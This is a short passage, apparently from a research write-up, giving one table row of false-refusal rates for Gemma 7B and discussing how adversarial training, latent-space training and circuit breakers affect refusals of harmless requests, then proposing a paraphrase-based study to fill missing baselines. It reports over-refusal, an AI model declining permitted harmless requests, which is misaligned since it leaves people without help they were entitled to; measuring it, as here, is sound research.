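| Gemma 7B | 20.0% | 28.5% | 16.5% | not tested | 30.5% |

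The adversarial training for Llama 2 is CAT, which is closely related to the latent method used for Llama 3. Circuit breakers caused the fewest false refusals on three of the four models, so reshaping activations doesn't necessarily make a model refuse more than ordinary refusal training does. But the table fills only one of the four cells, because it has no scores for the models before any of this training and none for reworded requests.

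The other three cells would take little work to fill. Researchers can download the chat models that these methods start from. They could send the same harmless requests, each in ten checked paraphrases, to the models before and after training, repeat each paraphrase a few times to measure chance variation, and compare how many requests each model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.
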